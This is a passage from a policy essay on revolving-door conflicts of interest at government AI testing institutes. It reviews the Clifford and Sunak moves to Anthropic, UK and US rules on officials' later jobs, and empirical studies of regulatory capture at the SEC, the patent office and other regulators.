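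Clifford meant to remain chair of ARIA, and officials had already agreed to this. According to McDonald (2026), a letter from the science minister to the Commons science committee, officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and assessed whether he could hold both posts. In August they agreed on conditions with the department's acting permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards to stop the company from gaining an advantage through what he learned at ARIA.

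Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, did not think this was enough. In her letter of 4 September, which the House of Commons published, she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it involving AI. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

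Her concern about information was strong. The chair of a research funder may learn that a small team has made a breakthrough long before the team publishes it. He would still know about it even if he left the room when the board voted on the team's next grant, and an AI company could use that knowledge to hire the team or copy its approach.

Clifford decided to resign two days after Onwurah wrote. In a statement quoted in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), he said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts could be true, since it is a distraction when MPs publicly question a chair.

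The business secretary asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to avoid decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately help the company. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these measures.

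McDonald said he was confident in the measures but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process. He did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve.

Clifford's resignation from ARIA also did not address the knowledge he had gained in Downing Street. Chemistry World reported that his plan had led to a £500 million fund for British AI. Darling (2026) complained in an openDemocracy opinion article, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, that British start-ups would now compete against the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist", who was supposed to champion them against American dominance.

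The published conditions of Clifford's adviser post, which DSIT had written for an investor, did little to prevent this. For ten weeks after leaving, he had to stay out of investment decisions at his company, Entrepreneur First. He also agreed to discuss with the permanent secretary how any inside information might affect his future investments, and he had to keep official information confidential. The conditions don't mention lobbying or a later job at an AI company.

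It is unclear when Clifford stopped being vice-chair of the UK institute. DSIT gave no end date for his place on its advisory board, and the government announced Jade Leung as vice-chair three weeks after Clifford joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he used the position to influence a test.

### How the British rules treated Sunak

The government applied more detailed restrictions to Rishi Sunak, who had set up the institute as prime minister. Former ministers must seek official advice before taking a new job within two years of leaving office. In 2025 Sunak asked to become a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then handled such requests, explains its reasoning in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

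The committee considered whether the job could be a reward for something Sunak had done in office. He had never met Anthropic one-to-one, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attended the Downing Street meeting of May 2023. Sunak said the company approached him only after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

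That test works well for a contract or a planning decision that benefits one company, but less well for AI policy, where a prime minister can help every developer at once by choosing voluntary testing over regulation. The committee was looking for a favour to one firm, though it acknowledged that Sunak's policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic".

In considering Sunak's inside information, the committee gave weight to the 14 months since he left office. The government had changed and AI had advanced, so much of what he knew was out of date. But the committee thought it "hard to demonstrate" that all of it was obsolete. It told him never to use privileged information. For two years from leaving office, he had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister, and he could not advise on bids or contracts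 with the British government.

The committee's strictest condition was that, for the same two years, Sunak could not lobby the government or initiate contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, because any approach from a former prime minister would look like lobbying. The committee imposed the limits although Sunak had said that the role was internal and that he would give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife. Compliance depended heavily on written assurances from him and the company.

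The two years began when Sunak left office, so only about ten months remained when the committee wrote. The restrictions on lobbying and on the content of his advice ended in July 2026, although Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying by MPs still applied to him.

Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already joined Anthropic. He had attended the May 2023 meeting as an observer and later applied for an advertised job in the company's external affairs team. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), published that June, barred him from engaging with the British government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left Downing Street.

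Clifford, by contrast, joined Anthropic 13 months after leaving his Downing Street post, to lead its work with governments, presumably including Britain's. The limits in McDonald's letter apply to Clifford's work at ARIA. The government did not say in the letter whether it had also restricted his contact with ministers as Anthropic's representative.

### White House advisers

In the United States, the companies have hired officials from both parties. The Daily Beast listed several former Biden officials at Anthropic besides Kelly, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Neither Buchanan nor Chhabra worked for the US institute.

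Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, went to OpenAI. He had been a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and by January 2026 he was at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reports that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Ball, who often criticises both the industry and the government, told Axios that a frontier lab was "a new kind of institution" and that he wanted to help shape it.

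His case shows why it is hard to infer an official's motives from their next job. He might have written friendlier policy because he hoped to work for a developer, or he might have held the same views all along, which made him attractive first to the administration and later to OpenAI. He spent months at a think tank between the two jobs, but we can't tell from that which explanation is right.

### What the rules mean for an ordinary tester

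Britain's rules on the jobs civil servants take after leaving government cover all staff, including technical staff, but are lighter for junior ones. By November 2025 the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, was advising former senior officials on new jobs. In *Speaker and Adviser, Gerson Lehrman Group* (2025), for example, it considered an application from a former Downing Street communications director. Departments decide the cases of less senior staff, who need to apply only if the new job creates a particular risk, such as when they have had recent official dealings with the new employer or access to its competitors' sensitive information.

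A researcher who had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would meet both conditions if she wanted to join either company. Her department could make her wait or limit what she worked on. But departments generally publish such decisions only for senior staff, so outsiders can't check how strictly they treat the institute's testers.

American law applies to technical staff too, but it restricts what they do in the new job more than which job they take. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that covers officials' shares, also covers their job negotiations. After they leave, section 207 permanently bars them from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter they worked on substantially. A tester could leave the US centre, join OpenAI the next day and advise her new colleagues on how to respond to the findings of a test she had run, as long as she did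 not disclose protected information. But she could not ask the centre to change those findings on OpenAI's behalf.

Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency to influence it on behalf of others. Section 207 makes an exception for purely scientific or technical information given under procedures the agency accepts. The exception is sensible if a former tester needs to explain a software fault, but in AI testing a technical explanation can be hard to separate from an argument for a milder conclusion.

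### Tours of duty

Officials who want short terms of service are trying to solve a recruitment problem. When Kratsios called for tours of duty at the US centre, he said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. A researcher may accept low pay for a year or two but not for a career. Short terms would also keep the centre's knowledge of the companies up to date.

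Some of these recruits may be on leave from a developer that has promised to take them back. Such a promise could make a tester braver, because she would not need to impress anyone to get her job back. But the promise helps only if the company can't withdraw it, and she would still have to work beside the people whose model she had criticised.

US law allows a federal employee to keep shares in a former employer or a right to return to it, but either can restrict the employee's government work. Section 208 counts an "arrangement concerning prospective employment" as a financial interest, so an official with a right to return to OpenAI would usually need a waiver to help test an OpenAI model. An official who kept OpenAI shares would usually need one too. Section 209 generally bars a company from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work, although the employee may stay in a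 former employer's pension or stock bonus plan.

The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office launched in December 2025, was designed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Its private partners, including OpenAI, agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards and could nominate their own employees to serve. This creates little conflict of interest for an engineer who repairs a tax agency's software. But if the US centre recruited testers this way, they would be testing models from some of the companies that had agreed to consider them for jobs.

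Under Britain's long-standing rules, someone lent to the civil service does not need approval to return to their employer, provided they then stay there for two years. The exemption makes sense if the worry is that a new employer is rewarding an official for a past favour, but it does not protect inside information. A researcher lent by an AI developer could return knowing how the government tests that developer's rivals. It is unclear whether any developer has lent staff to the UK institute.

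### Registers and cooling-off periods

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for the private auditors who its authors hope will check AI companies. Ball is one of the many co-authors, though the paper notes that they don't all endorse every claim. It recommends public registers of auditors' interests, limits on shareholdings, and waiting periods for people moving in either direction between an auditor and a company it audits. Governments could adopt similar rules for their own testers.

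Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct shares in the company under examination, while other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. This is a compromise, because many experts own such shares and can't quickly sell them if the company is private. A company's recent employees could still help with a narrow technical task under someone else's leadership. A team could get around these rules by appointing a lead auditor who signs whatever a conflicted colleague has written. Brundage and colleagues admit this, but point out that it can happen under any rules. They suggest that lead auditors be required to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

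A serious objection to a long cooling-off period is that government testers already accept much lower pay than the companies offer, and more restrictions would drive them away. The UK institute tests models from most of the leading developers, so a one-year ban on joining any company it had tested would rule out many of the best-paid jobs in the field. Someone hired for 12 months would then be restricted for another 12. People with recent company experience are the most likely to refuse such terms, and the institute finds them the hardest to replace.

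A government could reduce the deterrent by paying people while they wait. If 20 testers left the UK institute in a year and each received the institute's maximum salary of £145,000, the cost would be £2.9 million, or about 4% of its annual budget. Paying five people who left the US centre at the same rate would cost almost $1 million, nearly a tenth of what Congress gives the centre. Britain could probably afford this, but the US centre would have to give up some testing.

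A narrower rule would have fewer drawbacks. The wait could apply only to directors and to people who had led a test of the company they wanted to join. Others would promise not to help a new employer prepare for the institute's tests. Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions because the pool of experts is so small, as long as the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. It would also help to require testers to report job talks as soon as the talks begin, so a manager could move them to other work before they write the conclusions.

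The objection is much weaker against a public register. Listing former employers, remaining shares and later jobs would reduce staff members' privacy but not their pay, and few people who had already given up a company salary would refuse a post over it. A register could not show who privately hoped for a company job. But if it showed that most of the people who led tests of one company later went to work there, MPs and members of Congress could ask to see how those tests were written up.

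## What studies of other regulators found about hiring from industry

Researchers have compared the careers of nursing-home inspectors, securities lawyers, patent examiners and bank regulators with the work they did for their agencies. These older regulators have employed enough people for long enough for researchers to find patterns.

An official's past employer may have shaped her idea of what is normal, and she also has a reason to please a possible next employer. These two influences on her decisions are easy to confuse, but evidence that one exists does not show that the other does.

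### The effect of a past employer

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate attitudes that people might call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes to enforcement.

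But neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. A former manager might dislike heavy penalties and still impose them when a home broke the rules. The study's main weakness is that its clearest results concern what inspectors thought. People who become managers may also have been more lenient than their colleagues already, in which case the job did not change them.

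Two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry's interests. Critics replied that it was hard to separate this effect from party politics. A president who wants light regulation may appoint people from the industry, but might also find commissioners elsewhere who would vote the same way.

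deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, measured what officials did. The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, polices American securities markets. The researchers collected 284 civil cases that it brought over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. They judged how tough a case was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied it, and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive personally.

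The researchers could trace earlier jobs for 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. In 141 of these, the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. On all three measures, these lawyers' cases had about as tough outcomes as those of colleagues who had come from elsewhere, such as straight from law school. This held even for lawyers from firms that often defended clients against the SEC. It is the best evidence here that a past employer need not soften an official's decisions, although a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 195.

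A comparison within one agency also can't detect a belief that everyone there shares. An article in ProMarket reported that in January 2020, none of the middle or upper managers in the SEC's enforcement division had worked for the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. The article described this as a possible sign of "cultural capture". If former defence lawyers train the newcomers, someone straight out of law school may adopt their assumptions, and the two groups will then behave alike. The same could happen at an AI institute if former DeepMind employees teach a university researcher how to test models.

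Leaders may matter more than ordinary staff. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive and offer a different account of how industry might capture the agency. They worry that the heads of its divisions may bring in cultural biases, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). That concern applies to the AI institutes too, because most of the recruits known by name from AI companies held senior posts.

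### Two predictions about the next job

Economists disagree about how an official who hopes to work for an industry will regulate it. The "rent-seeking" hypothesis is that she will go easy on firms, because they hire former officials for their connections or to thank them for past favours. The "human capital" hypothesis is that she will be strict, because firms hire officials for their skill, and winning a difficult case shows how good she is.

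Of the 336 SEC lawyers, 103 left for private law firms. Where their cases included damages, the amounts were larger than in other lawyers' cases, but the other two measures showed no difference. The pattern was clearer when deHaan and colleagues ranked the firms by how often they had defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the ranking, those who joined one three-quarters of the way up had cases with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC had charged the chief executive. The firms with the most use for an SEC lawyer's knowledge were therefore hiring the tougher lawyers, which supports the human capital hypothesis.

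These lawyers may have been more able, and would have won big cases whatever their career plans. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for lawyers' experience and whether they had attended an Ivy League law school. They also pointed out that the explanation matters little to the public, which got tougher enforcement either way.

There was some evidence of rent-seeking. Damages were lower when the defending firms employed many former SEC lawyers, possibly because those lawyers could influence their old colleagues. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were also less tough, by some measures, if they had worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials.

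The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC brought. The agency does not publish the names of companies it investigated but took no action against, so the data would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer's client by dropping an investigation. Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers, apparently this one, to argue that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. The watchdog group POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of quantitative analysis may not be suited to measuring the revolving door's subtler effects. POGO had earlier described individual cases, including Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, in which it thought the revolving door had led to lax oversight. Both sides could be right, because a few officials could do serious favours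 without noticeably changing the average.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for the same effect among American bank regulators. They collected 34,064 career histories from a professional networking website and compared moves between regulatory agencies and private employers with the number of severe penalties the agencies imposed in each state and year. When enforcement was heavy, more staff left the agencies for industry, and even more people joined the agencies. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer staff should have left at such times.

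This counts against a simple exchange of favours, but the researchers think it fits "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn complicated rules in government and then earn more by helping banks follow them. Such officials have a reason to favour complicated rules, so the public may suffer from needless complexity even if no official is lenient.

Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "naïve to some extent". They did not link individual officials' decisions to the banks that later hired them. A banking crisis could also explain the pattern, because regulators would impose more penalties while banks hired more people who understood them.

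In Australia, Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing home inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathise with the homes' problems. This seems to support the rent-seeking hypothesis, but people who already like an industry are also more likely to want to work in it. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. These departures could make an agency softer over time, even if no one did a firm any favours.

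### How the patent study rules out other explanations

People choose their own careers, so in all these studies, those who leave for industry may have been different from the start. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) dealt with this problem best, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* They studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors apply through law firms, and many examiners later work for those firms.

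Patent examiners who later joined a firm granted more patents than their colleagues did. This is weak evidence of bias, because lenient examiners may be more likely to leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore compared each examiner's decisions about the firm that later hired her with her decisions about other firms.

Suppose an examiner approves 65% of applications from most firms but 80% of those from the firm that later hires her. Leniency toward all firms can't explain the gap of 15 percentage points, because it would have raised both figures. But the firm that hires her may file better applications. If other examiners approve its applications 5 points more often than those of other firms, quality probably explains 5 points of the gap, leaving 10 unexplained.

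The researchers made this adjustment across 1,023,669 applications filed between late 2001 and 2015. They found that examiners were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve an application from a firm that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6%. With fewer adjustments, the relative increase was as high as 17.6%. Examiners could not have caused this by picking easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigned work within each specialist group more or less at random.

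Another possible innocent explanation was that an examiner happened to receive excellent applications from one firm, approved most of them, came to admire the firm and applied for a job there. She would look biased even though she had judged every application fairly. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation in several ways.

The researchers first excluded the firm that later hired an examiner and looked at other firms in the same ZIP code, where she might also have hoped to work. Examiners approved these firms' applications about 5 percentage points more often. The advantage for later employers also averaged 7.4 points when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points when they were adding many. Honest admiration for a firm should not vary with the economy, so this difference suggests that job prospects influenced examiners' decisions.

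They also used the location of each examiner's university, because people often take jobs near where they studied and examiners chose their universities before they had seen any firm's applications. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university. Those who stayed at the patent office were not, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

The last check used citations to measure the quality of the patents. Other inventors cited the patents granted to examiners' later employers 21% to 27% less often than usual. If those employers had filed better applications, their patents should have been cited at least as often as usual, so the gap suggests that examiners had approved weaker inventions.

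This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job can make officials lenient. It does not show that examiners and firms made secret deals, since an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why such leniency is hard to police. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose, but officials can trade leniency for jobs without one because they can see how the industry has treated officials in the past.

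The study provides little evidence about past employers, because the patent office recruits most examiners straight from university. It also can't show whether the revolving door does more harm than good. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues, possibly because the hope of a better job made those who left more careful with every firm except the ones they wanted to join.

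The patent and SEC studies measured different things, which helps to reconcile their results. None of the SEC lawyers joined a firm they had opposed in one of the cases, so deHaan and colleagues measured how tough the lawyers were in general. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how officials treated the firms that later hired them. An ambitious official could be strict with most firms but lenient with one they hoped to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann also summarise similar findings about credit-rating analysts. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, though one study found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

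### How far the findings apply to AI testers

AI testing is more like patent examination than SEC litigation in that a tester may judge the products of the company she later joins. A law firm that specialises in SEC cases can get more work when the SEC is tough, because its clients need more help. An AI company gains little from a harsh public report on its own model, though it may want to hire the person who found the flaws. Testers therefore have a reason to look thoroughly for problems but describe them gently.

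The patent study could detect bias because examiners dealt with many firms, including some they had no wish to join. The AI institutes test models from a handful of companies, and a tester might welcome an offer from any of them. If she softened every report equally, comparing her reports across companies would not reveal the bias.

There are also too few decisions to compare. Suppose officials approve 63% of ordinary applications and 71.5% of those from firms that later hire them, a gap like the one in the patent study. By a standard statistical formula, a researcher would need about 470 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The US centre had done only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, and an evaluation does not end in a yes or no.

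Institutes also have no reason to assign tests at random. A manager would naturally give an OpenAI model to someone who used to work at OpenAI. If her report then differed from her colleagues' reports, it would be hard to tell whether loyalty or better knowledge of the company's methods explained the difference.

The pay gap with industry may also be much larger for AI testers than for patent examiners. After two years, patent examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000, about one and a half to two times as much. An AI company may offer a tester at the UK institute about ten times their institute salary. Larger rewards strengthen both the temptation to please a company and the incentive to impress it, so we can't tell from the pay gap which effect is stronger.

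Uncertainty about the risk itself may be the greatest obstacle to detecting bias towards companies at an AI institute. Tabakovic and Wollmann could use citations to check roughly whether examiners had approved weak patents, but researchers have no similar check for a judgement about loss of control. An institute that calls an AI agent's unauthorised actions a minor concern may be protecting the company, or it may be right. Outside experts could review the raw test results with the companies' names removed and compare their conclusions with the published ones. That might expose favouritism towards one company, but it would miss an error that the institute and the outside experts share.

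*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in AI than elsewhere because innovation is rapid, industry knows more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how these conditions affect officials who test AI.

### What experts think about AI companies' influence

The closest research on AI relies on expert opinion. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, mostly with American researchers and policy specialists. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

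Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the issues that policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The revolving door was on the list but was not among the six most common answers. In seven interviews, experts mentioned "cultural capture through status", in which policymakers defer to people from companies they admire. An institute could be open to that influence even if none of its staff wanted to work for a company.

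Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They were more concerned about weak regulation, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors.

The interviews record what these experts believed about AI policy in general, not testing institutes. They do not measure whether any form of influence changed an official decision. Wei and colleagues held the interviews in January and February 2024, before Geoffrey Irving started work at the UK institute or Paul Christiano joined the American one.

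In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The university compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study lists methods but does not measure how well they work. News coverage is also unlikely to show how testers' careers influence their work, because a reporter at an AI summit will seldom learn that an official softened a sentence in a technical report.
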